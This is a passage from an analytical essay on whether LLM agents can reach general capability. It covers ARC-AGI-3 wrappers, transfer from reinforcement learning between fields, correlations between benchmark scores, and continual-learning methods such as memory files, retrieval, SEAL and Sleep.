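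In practice, though, a better model can replace a specialised wrapper. At extra-high effort, switching from GPT-5.5 to Sol in the basic agent raised the score by 20 points, about as much as adding the specialised wrapper to GPT-5.5. Rodionov also cites a study in which Bandel and colleagues tried five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. The choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of design, although design still mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 overtook Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2, which fits the same pattern.

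General wrappers, by contrast, may help stronger models more than weaker ones. On the public games, Sol at maximum effort scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's official wrapper, 38.3% when Bigio and Sanders preserved its reasoning and condensed its history, and 89.6% in Rodionov's basic agent, which added files and the ability to write programs. OpenAI and Rodionov ran their tests separately and under different rules, and Rodionov's agent also received pictures of the screen, so tools may not explain the whole difference. But these gains are far larger than the 8 points Sol then got from a specialised wrapper, so most of what it needed from a wrapper was general-purpose.

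An earlier result suggests that such tools are not enough without a good model. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to play the games with memory and the ability to run code. Like GPT-4 in AutoGPT, it had the tools to do much better than it did. In May 2026 it scored 5.2%, at a cost of $2,912, according to a copy of the community leaderboard in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*.

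### Does a specialised wrapper count as general capability?

The same leaderboard lists another system built by ARC Prize, the Human Intelligence Harness, with a score of 95.3% in April 2026, when the best models were scoring below 1% in the official wrapper. ARC Prize describes the harness as having the maximum human intelligence built into it, meaning that people had worked out how to play the games and put what they learned into the software. This shows why a score means little unless one knows what is in the wrapper. If the rules of the games changed, people would have to do that work again.

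ARC Prize now requires entries on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* to be general-purpose, although it does not check most of the scores. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built, so December's winning score of 72.56% doesn't show that the system could do anything else. The score may still show that a method works, and someone could later apply that method more widely.

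Rodionov's specialised agent is a harder case. It contains no information about any individual game, and its main instructions, to keep orderly records and write down how things work, would be good advice for almost any unfamiliar task. But its software is organised around levels, attempts and restarts, and Rodionov tested it only on ARC-AGI-3. The basic agent has a better claim to be general, because the same version also worked on mazes and command-line tasks. A sensible rule would count a wrapper as part of a general system only if its developers finished it before they knew what the tasks would be. Under this rule, a company could still give its agent tools, memory and advice on how to work, but could not add a new procedure each time the agent failed at a task.

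The distinction will matter less if models can write specialised wrappers for themselves. Hao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 study how a weaker model, GPT-5 mini, handled about 20 practice tasks in each field, then rewrite GPT-5 mini's instructions, tools and memory. On 13 tests covering software, data analysis, mathematics and the use of apps, the resulting agents averaged 66.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative. When GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, the results were worse than those of human-designed wrappers in most fields. A strong enough model can do some of an engineer's work, and a system that did this for every new task without help would arguably have the ability that Rodionov's agents lacked.

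Developers can also use a wrapper's advice only during training. In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one model write hints for another during reinforcement learning, then removed the hints for the final test. The second model still outperformed one trained without hints by 7.2 percentage points on simulated household tasks. Some of what engineers now put into wrappers may therefore end up in the model's weights. But in both studies the developers already had practice tasks and a way to score the results, which an agent facing a completely new kind of work may not have.

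## Do skills trained in one field carry over to others?

An agent given a new kind of work that has no practice tasks has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. When training on one kind of task improves performance on another, researchers call it transfer. The sufficiency view predicts a lot of transfer, because practice on many checkable tasks should build general habits, such as breaking a job into parts and checking the result, that help even in fields with no training tasks. The missing-ingredient view predicts that each field will need its own training tasks and that agents will be competent only at work close to those tasks.

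### Patel's dilemma

Developers buy training environments from a supply chain of companies. An environment is a simulated workplace where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Some environments teach models to use a web browser, others to build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that this spending is a sign that AGI is not close, because teaching models Excel in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and AGI is not imminent if they won't.

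Patel illustrates this with a biologist he met at a dinner. Part of her work is to look at slides and decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the table said developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed what makes human workers valuable. He argues that it isn't worthwhile to build a separate training pipeline for each small task, such as reading slides prepared one laboratory's way, when most jobs involve a hundred such tasks a day.

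He accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once and copy the skill to every user, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

The dilemma's weak point is the word "soon". A developer that expects models to learn on the job in three years may still build an Excel environment if it pays for itself in one. The spending therefore shows what models cannot do today, but it is weaker evidence of what developers expect.

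A deeper reply is that training environments may teach a model to learn on the job. Pretraining offers a precedent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that models trained only to predict fairly uncurated web text overtook systems that specialists had built for particular language tasks. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. If environments work the same way, a model trained in enough of them should do better in new ones.

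### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. Most models' gains had not carried over to other fields. The training method predicted which models' gains did, so Huan and colleagues compared two methods on the same base model, Qwen3-14B, using only mathematics problems. One version learned to copy solutions written by a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. The table gives average scores in per cent.

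| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Copying solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while training it to copy examples lowered the score to 21.9%. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens text the model already tends to write, so it changes the model less. The words it made more likely were mostly logical connectives such as "but" and "so". Copying also changed the likelihood of many words unrelated to the task.

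The averages exaggerate the transfer somewhat. Reinforcement learning raised the score on one planning test from 10.7% to 65.4%, but imitation training raised it to 68.6%, so the base model may have been failing at the answer format more than at planning. Excluding that test, the average gain from reinforcement learning on other reasoning is about 10 points instead of 21.

A later experiment casts doubt on what was transferring. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts at a time. Training on mathematics raised its score on short programming tasks from 58.5% to 82.9%, but training on ordinary chat requests raised it to 82.3%. The chat training also raised the mathematics score from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as much as training on mathematics did (79.8%). It scored each response with a reward model, a network trained to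 predict which responses people prefer, without checking whether the answers were correct.

The model may have improved at mathematics after training on chat because it already knew the mathematics and almost any sensible training made it use what it knew, rather than because skills carried over from chat. Most of the gains in mathematics and code appeared with only 1,000 prompts, which are very few to learn a field from.

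### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, then the pretraining data limits how far skills can transfer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right.

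Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 5% of the time each. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 80% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, average success rises from 5% to 40%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving each one, while the trained model can still solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Copying a stronger model's solutions, however, did add new ways of reasoning. Together with Huan's results, this suggests that copying can add some abilities but damages others, while reinforcement learning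 preserves existing abilities but may add little.

Critics replied that lucky guesses inflate the base models' scores, since a model that tries hundreds of numbers will sometimes hit the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if a minimum share of the attempts succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) confirms that base models catch up on pass@k, but attributes this to right answers reached by flawed reasoning. But guessing can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. A program is also very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

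Other experiments found new abilities that the totals had hidden. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but as it continued, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When the researchers used only problems on which all eight training attempts had failed, the trained model solved more within 256 attempts than the base model did. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. This is encouraging, but the base model might catch up if given more attempts.

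Carrying skills over can mean combining known skills or inventing a new method. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had a model write programs that simulate moving objects. After practising skills such as rotating a box and moving a box separately, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined them, up from almost none. It stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) also found near-zero success in most settings where a mathematics problem needed a new strategy, and combining skills worked less reliably than in *RL Grokking Recipe*. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training on it carried over to longer problems and to solution structures the model had not seen.

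*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same boundary in a test with data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. Models practised building a search tree that sorts items by one number, then had to build one that sorts points by several coordinates. This practice helped only a little, while training directly on the harder tree helped much more. The result is close to what the missing-ingredient view predicts for whole fields. It also shows that the existing method can teach the missing skill once someone supplies the tasks.

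How far training can take a model beyond its base version seems to depend on where the model starts and how informative the reward is. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the question therefore has no single answer. A model that hardly ever succeeds learns almost nothing from pass-or-fail rewards, and *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a large improvement under such rewards may need exponentially many checks. Rewards for partial progress can get around this. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that when these rewards are detailed and correct, models can learn behaviour the base model had practically no chance of producing. But someone has to know what partial progress looks like in each field, which brings back the field-by-field work that Patel had in mind.

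### Do agents carry skills into new environments?

Patel's argument is about agents, whose skills have transferred less well than mathematical reasoning. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five environments (a web shop, a search engine, a simulated household, a grid world and a crafting game) and tested them in the other four. A model with 7 billion parameters improved by an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and by 3.4 points in the others. A model with 3 billion parameters improved nearly as much in the others, by 3.3 points.

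The average combines large gains and large losses. Training on the search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score in the web shop from 28.6% to 47.1%, because both tasks reward good search queries. Training in the grid world instead lowered the score to 10.3%. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the model had come to depend on that list.

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta got worse results with Llama 3.1 8B in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026). They first gave the model basic familiarity with three of four environments, then trained separate copies in one environment each. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and SciWorld is a simulated laboratory. The figures are success rates in per cent.

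| Trained in | Household | Web shop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Web shop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every copy got much better at the environment it was trained in and worse at the other three. For example, training in the simulated household nearly halved success in the laboratory, even though both involve handling objects in similar ways.

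Some of this damage was easy to prevent. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the training environments, such as the colour of a wall, so that the agent had to pick out what mattered. With this change, the agent trained in the web shop scored 25.8% in the household, compared with 17.0% without it, and did better than before any training. Narrow practice had evidently taught the agent to rely on quirks of one environment. More varied training should fix that sort of problem, so these single-environment results are not a fair test of what developers could achieve by training on thousands of environments.

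*Agent-World* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It used an LLM to build 1,978 environments with working tools and databases, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on increasing numbers of them. The average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, with smaller gains after about 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) found the same pattern with fewer environments. Variety also helped when the amount of training stayed the same. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), spreading 20,000 programming problems over four kinds of task instead of one made the model better at mathematics.

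These results partly support the reply to Patel. The falling gains don't in themselves count against it, because pretraining also gives diminishing returns. How far the skills carried over matters more. About half of *Agent-World*'s average gain came from one web-search test, on which the score rose from 7% to 47%. On a small set of browser-control tasks, the model scored 4% both before and after training. It had also been trained on 40,000 runs generated by another model before reinforcement learning, so the environments may not account for all of the improvement. And since all four tests involve calling software tools, they resemble the training much more than reading a slide resembles using Excel.

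All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may be better at carrying skills over to new fields. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games is a reason to think so, but OpenAI has not published the experiment that would show it. In that experiment, developers would train a large model on some fields and test it on others they had deliberately left out.

### What does it mean that benchmark scores rise together?

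Without such experiments, people often look for transfer in benchmark scores. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

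In 2025, Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. One such sum captured about half of the variation, and the benchmarks with the largest weights all had weights of the same sign. Psychologists find a similar general factor in people's test results. This pattern does not by itself show that LLMs have one underlying ability or that training in any field improves it.

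Scores in different subjects could rise together even if no skills transferred between them. A developer might have separate teams for law and chemistry, each raising its own subject's score by 10 points a year without affecting the other's. Five yearly models might then score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 in both subjects. The scores would correlate perfectly, but only because the developer had improved both subjects separately. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world. In its "deep" world, one ability drives performance in every subject, so improving that ability raises all the scores.

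Training for the tests makes it even harder to tell whether skills carry over. Developers collect data for the popular benchmarks, and evaluators then calculate correlations from those same benchmarks. Abilities that nobody trains or tests would be the best evidence, but they are missing from the analysis. A person's scores are more informative because most people have not spent years practising for every test in the set. Comparing models released years apart causes a similar problem. A 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model on almost any benchmark, so benchmarks that cover both will correlate with each other.

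In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are, so a strong general factor doesn't rule out a missing ability. The number of factors is also unsettled. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study of LLMs found three and another found only one, and says researchers may need a different range of tests for AI than for people.

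The variation that the general factor doesn't explain offers a little evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI's second component, which was only borderline significant, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were relatively good at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. If a single ability drove all the scores, that focus should have raised the mathematics scores too.

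Developers might reach very broad competence even in a contingent world. Epoch AI quotes Steve Newman, who asks how far they can get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution", which means training on nearly everything users will ask for. Epoch AI doubts there is a limit in principle, but developers would have to pay for every improvement. A system built this way might meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI but not ARC Prize's.

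### Where ability is still uneven

If trained skills carry over freely, models should improve about as much in fields without automatic checks as in mathematics and code. Yin and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Short programs | Open-ended requests |
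|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answers checked | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics helped with open-ended requests, but only about half as much as training on chat. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3%. Adding chat prompts and a reward model closed most of the gap, with almost no loss in mathematical performance. So the weakness was easy to fix, but the fix was training aimed at open-ended requests.

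The judge was another LLM, so the scores measure what an LLM prefers, which may differ from what a good reader prefers. Reward models have a similar limit because they learn from people's choices between responses, and someone comparing two short answers may not notice the qualities that make a novel worth finishing.

Prose is the clearest everyday example. In late November 2026, when models were producing new results in mathematics, Zvi wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. He quoted Kelsey Piper, a journalist who tests whether models can write detective fiction in the style of the 1920s and 1930s. She finds an obscure novel that is barely in the training data, if at all, gives the model the lead-up to a scene and asks it to predict what comes next. Astra was the "runaway winner", but she still found it very hard to get good prose from any model. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work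 on the ten-ability definition of AGI, disagreed and called Google's Gemini Neon "great at writing". These are experienced users' opinions, and none includes a measurement that settles the disagreement.

Piper also noticed that models write better when she asks them to predict a passage than when she asks them to write one. Pretraining teaches models to predict text, including a lot of good fiction. They may therefore already have some of the skill, and later training may fail to bring it out or even interfere with it. In that case, improving their prose would depend more on a better reward than on a new kind of learner. Nobody yet has a program that can tell a good chapter from a bad one the way a set of tests can tell whether code works.

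## Can a model learn on the job while its weights stay fixed?

Better rewards might teach models to write well in general, but they can't teach them what one particular editor likes. A new employee learns that over months of corrections. In June 2025, Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this kind of learning makes people useful at work more than raw intelligence does, and that LLMs lack it.

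Patel spent more than a hundred hours building LLM tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what he and the audience liked, but the LLM stayed at five. Within a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended.

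Patel compares teaching an LLM to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose the teacher instead sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no student will learn to play just by reading them, and Patel says notes are the only way users can teach an LLM.

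Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* questions whether the notes would fail. They could run to millions of tokens and include programs as well as advice, and the teacher could send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as necessary. Zvi thinks that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly, though that would show his skill more than the model's. For Patel's essays, he suggests the simpler approach of starting each session with a collection of Patel's past rewrites. He also points out that employers invest far more in training people. An American doctor needs four years of medical school and four of residency after college, and hardly anyone has put comparable effort into training an AI for one job.

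The saxophone is an extreme case because players can put almost none of their skill into words. An editor's taste is easier to convey, since a model can imitate examples of it. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for jobs where people rely on things they can't explain or show in a few examples.

Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel, doubted that the inability to learn on the job is usually the main obstacle. At the time, agents did worse on software tasks than a person given three hours, mostly because they were confused or bad at acting independently. That explanation has weakened as agents have improved at long tasks, so whether they can learn on the job now matters more.

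### What the substitutes keep and lose

Suppose a travel agency uses an LLM agent to answer customers' emails. In the first week, the owner makes three corrections. She tells the agent a hotel in Lisbon has no lift. She says refunds above €200 need her approval, because someone once cheated the agency. And she rewrites its replies to angry customers without explaining her changes. In week 60, she raises the refund limit to €500.

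The work produces 150,000 tokens a week, and the model's context holds a million. The context fills up during the seventh week, and by week 100 the complete record is 15 million tokens. The agency can use several substitutes for learning, which fail in different ways.

| Substitute | How it works | What remains in week 100 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The model rereads the record word for word | The last six weeks or so, including recent rewrites | All three corrections from the first week |
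| Compaction | The model condenses old text when the context fills | Probably the refund limit | Probably the reason for it, and the exact wording of the rewrites |
| Note files | The model writes down what seems important | The lift and the refund limit, if it noted them | Anything it did not notice or could not describe; it may also still have the old limit |
| Retrieval | The wrapper searches saved emails and adds matches to the context | Any email, if the agent searches for the right thing | Patterns spread over hundreds of emails |
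| Periodic retraining | The developer releases a new model every few months | Better writing and reasoning in general | The agency's own details, unless they were in the training data |

A good wrapper combines these, but the agent can still miss relevant information. Suppose a customer asks for a hotel near the tram in Lisbon and mentions that she is travelling with her elderly mother. An employee who knew the hotel would mention the lift. The agent might search for trams and never find the email about lifts, because the customer didn't ask about them.

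Compaction tends to lose the reasons behind decisions. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary did not explain why they had made it. Zvi suggests putting the reason in a code comment, where the agent will see it before making the change. That works if someone knows in advance which reasons will matter. Zahn and Chana found that compaction lost 60% of facts, according to *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026).

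### Do agents with these memories improve?

Models with fixed weights do learn on the job, though only modestly in the best-controlled test. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of related tasks in six fields. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and scores higher if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

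A rising score would not prove learning, because later questions might be easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each agent twice on the same tasks, once with its history and once starting afresh each time. They calculated

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The table shows average gains over the six fields.

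| Kind of memory | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Notes kept by the model | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Company's own coding agent, with compaction | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically | 20.2% | – |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each task | 8.6% | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, although one of them, Mem0, tied with it. The agents learned to forecast sales and to map radio channels, but improved very little at poker, software or disease studies. They often held on to an early mistake even after feedback showed it was wrong.

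Each sequence contains only tens of tasks, which gives full history an advantage it would not have in the travel agency. By week 100, an agent there would have to rely on the kinds of memory that mostly did worse in these tests. However, the models tested came before GPT-6 Astra, which may keep better notes.

Tablan and colleagues got larger improvements in a simulated bank's customer service. Their agent's weights stayed fixed, but after each conversation it wrote a rule for next time to an external memory. It repeated the same 97 tasks over four rounds, so it could use rules from earlier attempts. With Mistral Large, an openly available model, feedback on only whether it had succeeded raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent that could search the bank's policies but had no memory. Showing it the correct actions after each failure raised the rate to 2.6 times. With Claude Sonnet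 5, these corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

Since the tasks repeat, the agent can succeed by remembering the answer. That is useful in a bank, where the same problems keep coming up, but it is much less than a person learns from a year of varied cases. Even with the answers supplied, the Mistral agent solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. Their most interesting result is that each model did better when it read the memory the other had built, so a company could keep an agent's experience when it changed models.

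*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an agent compares two versions of a processor design, investigates a bug, adapts a fix, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. Agents must pass each assignment to reach the next. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 47.7% of assignments when it could revise failed work once after feedback, and completing 28 of the 120 tasks.

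At the five successive stages, Opus 5 passed 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the tasks that reached each one. These rates can't show whether the agent learned or got worse as it went along, because later stages are harder and only the tasks that went well reach them. Nobody ran the same agents with their memories erased between tasks, a comparison that *Continual Learning Exam* itself recommends.

The low scores also partly reflect strict marking. To pass an assignment, the agent must meet all of its requirements, of which there are about 27. If it met each one 97% of the time independently, it would pass only 44% of assignments. The grader, another LLM, agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements, so across about 27 of them it could easily fail some work that deserved to pass.

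*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out another problem with tests based on familiar work: an agent that improves may have learned a new rule or may only have recalled something from pretraining. Hidden rules like those in Asawa's database help tell the two apart.

### Why not just update the weights?

People don't keep a year's experience in a notebook, and the obvious alternative to notes for an LLM is to keep training it. One difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new skill destroys an old one. Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 5, and an old skill works whenever w₁ + w₂ = 10. A new skill requires w₁ = 8. Training on the new skill alone raises w₁ to 8 and leaves w₂ at 5, so the sum becomes 13 and the old skill fails. Weights of 8 and 2 would support both skills, but nothing in the new training pushes w₂ down.

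Mixing old examples into the new training would reduce forgetting, which is why developers can add knowledge when they retrain a model on a large, varied dataset. Retraining this way after every working day would be very expensive, and Tablan and colleagues note that each update also needs new safety tests. A company that trained a separate model for every customer would have to store and run all of them, though it can reduce the cost with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

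The other difficulty is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024). They trained networks on a long series of image tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. With standard training, the networks learned well at first but eventually did no better on new tasks than a shallow network, which has far less capacity to learn. Some of their units had stopped responding to any input, and others duplicated one another.

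Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training.

1. The algorithm keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness. It multiplies the size of the unit's output by the total size of the weights that carry that output onward.
2. At each update, it selects a tiny fraction of the units with the lowest scores, leaving out any it replaced recently.
3. It gives these units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the change does not immediately disturb the network's output.
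4. Ordinary training then finds a use for them.

In a layer of 1,000 units, a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per update would mean one new unit every 100 updates. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn throughout the experiments, but they were much smaller than an LLM. Old skills also remain at risk. A unit that matters only when the travel agency does its annual accounts could look useless for the rest of the year and be replaced.

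### Methods that do change the weights

Test-time training builds a small training set from the problem being solved and trains the model on it. For a grid puzzle with three example pairs, the system can hide one output and train the model to produce it from its input and the other two pairs, then repeat this with rotated or recoloured versions. The system usually discards the weight changes before the next puzzle, so the model does not carry over what it learned.

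SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model to write its own training data. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of implications. Separate copies of the model train on each set and then answer questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the sets that helped. This takes a lot of compute because each attempt involves a training run, and repeated updates can still cause forgetting.

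*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a Google design called Hope, which adds blocks of weights that keep changing during use, but more slowly than the context does. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every million, so the fast block can pick up new information while the slow one retains information that has persisted. The paper reports that Hope predicts text and finds details in long documents better than a standard transformer, but neither test resembles months of work.

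Hope only postpones forgetting, because all its knowledge still has to fit into the same number of weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with periods of "sleep", in which the model takes in nothing new. The system first activates unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the fast blocks have learned, so the new knowledge does not overwrite the old. The model then generates practice material and trains on the most useful part, a stage based on SEAL. The table gives the paper's results for both tasks, in per cent.

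| Method | Questions about one passage | Questions after learning 200 passages | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to weights | 31.9 | 31.9 | 0 |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 | – |
| Test-time training | – | – | 10 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 | 72.5 |
| Sleep | 48.9 | 46.2 | 80 |

The models answered the questions without access to the passages. Training on the original text hardly helped, but training on material the model had written about it helped a lot. Even with the best method, the models answered fewer than half the questions, and an agent with the passages in a file could look up the answers. The puzzle scores are weak evidence of which method is better. The test had only eight puzzles, chosen to leave out ones that standard methods could not solve, and the difference between SEAL and Sleep is less than one puzzle.

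A translation test is more relevant to a job. The model learned two languages absent from its pretraining, one after the other. A model that relied on its context lost most of what it had gained, and ordinary training badly damaged translation of at least one of the languages. After three stages of sleep, the model translated both almost as well as when it had learned only one. This is good evidence that consolidation can reduce forgetting, at least in small models and over two lessons. An agent in its hundredth week would need consolidation to work over thousands of lessons, and it is unclear how long the supply of unused weights would last.

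*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes models that also turn recent context into lasting weights before clearing it. In a November 2026 preprint, covered in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights directly, without training. Its best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The same article describes an MIT experiment in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's mathematics score from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small edit probably let the model use mathematics it already knew, so it doesn't show that a model can learn a job this way.

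### What would count as ordinary engineering?

Defenders of the current paradigm can easily accept periodic retraining, since developers already do it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested in reply to Patel that periodic retraining could gradually turn into learning on the job if developers added a round of training every week and then every day, using more and more data from real work. The start-up Trajectory already sells a version of this. According to Inc. Russia, it collects feedback from a customer's workplace software and automatically retrains an openly available model on it. Inc. Russia gives no measurements of how much the models improve.

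SEAL and test-time training are harder to classify because they change the weights during use but rely on familiar networks and training methods. A defender could reasonably call them engineering. Hope and Sleep go further by changing how the network stores knowledge. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that Google describes Sleep as working within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people set. Sleep is therefore less radical than a model redesigning itself, but it is still a new way of learning.

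Someone like Greg Brockman, who regards the location of memory as a detail, might accept even Sleep. But if agents needed Sleep to become good employees, notes and retrieval would not be enough, though LLMs might still be able to reach general capability.

### The learning curve that is missing

There appears to be no good published study of whether deployed agents improve with experience over months in a real job. The benchmarks above use simulated work and short sequences. A company's records would be hard to interpret, because developers replace the model every few months and any improvement might come from the new model.

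A good study would keep the model and the wrapper the same throughout. Each month, it would give unseen cases of similar difficulty to the agent, to a copy of the agent with its memory erased, and to a person who started the job on the same day. Graders would not know who had done the work. The study would then plot the quality of each one's work against time in the job. These invented scores show one possible result.

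| | Week 1 | Week 10 | Week 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with its memory | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| Same agent, memory erased | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| New employee | 45 | 65 | 90 |

Experience raises the agent's score by 11 points by week 10 and by 14 by week 100. The agent learns the facts and rules that fit into notes, then nearly stops improving, and the employee overtakes it. Patel's argument predicts roughly this pattern. If notes and retrieval are enough, the agent should keep improving alongside the employee.

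The study should also plot how much time the supervisor spends on corrections, since an agent that scores 74 only because someone checks every email has not learned the job. It should score different kinds of work separately. In the travel agency, the agent could get better at refunds because of one line in a notes file. Patel would find it much harder to dismiss steady improvement in its replies to angry customers, which the owner never explained how to write.

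## Can language models produce new ideas?

Many sceptics think LLM agents could become excellent at a job but would never add anything to the field. They argue that LLMs can recombine existing ideas but will not originate important ones, because they learn by predicting what people have written.

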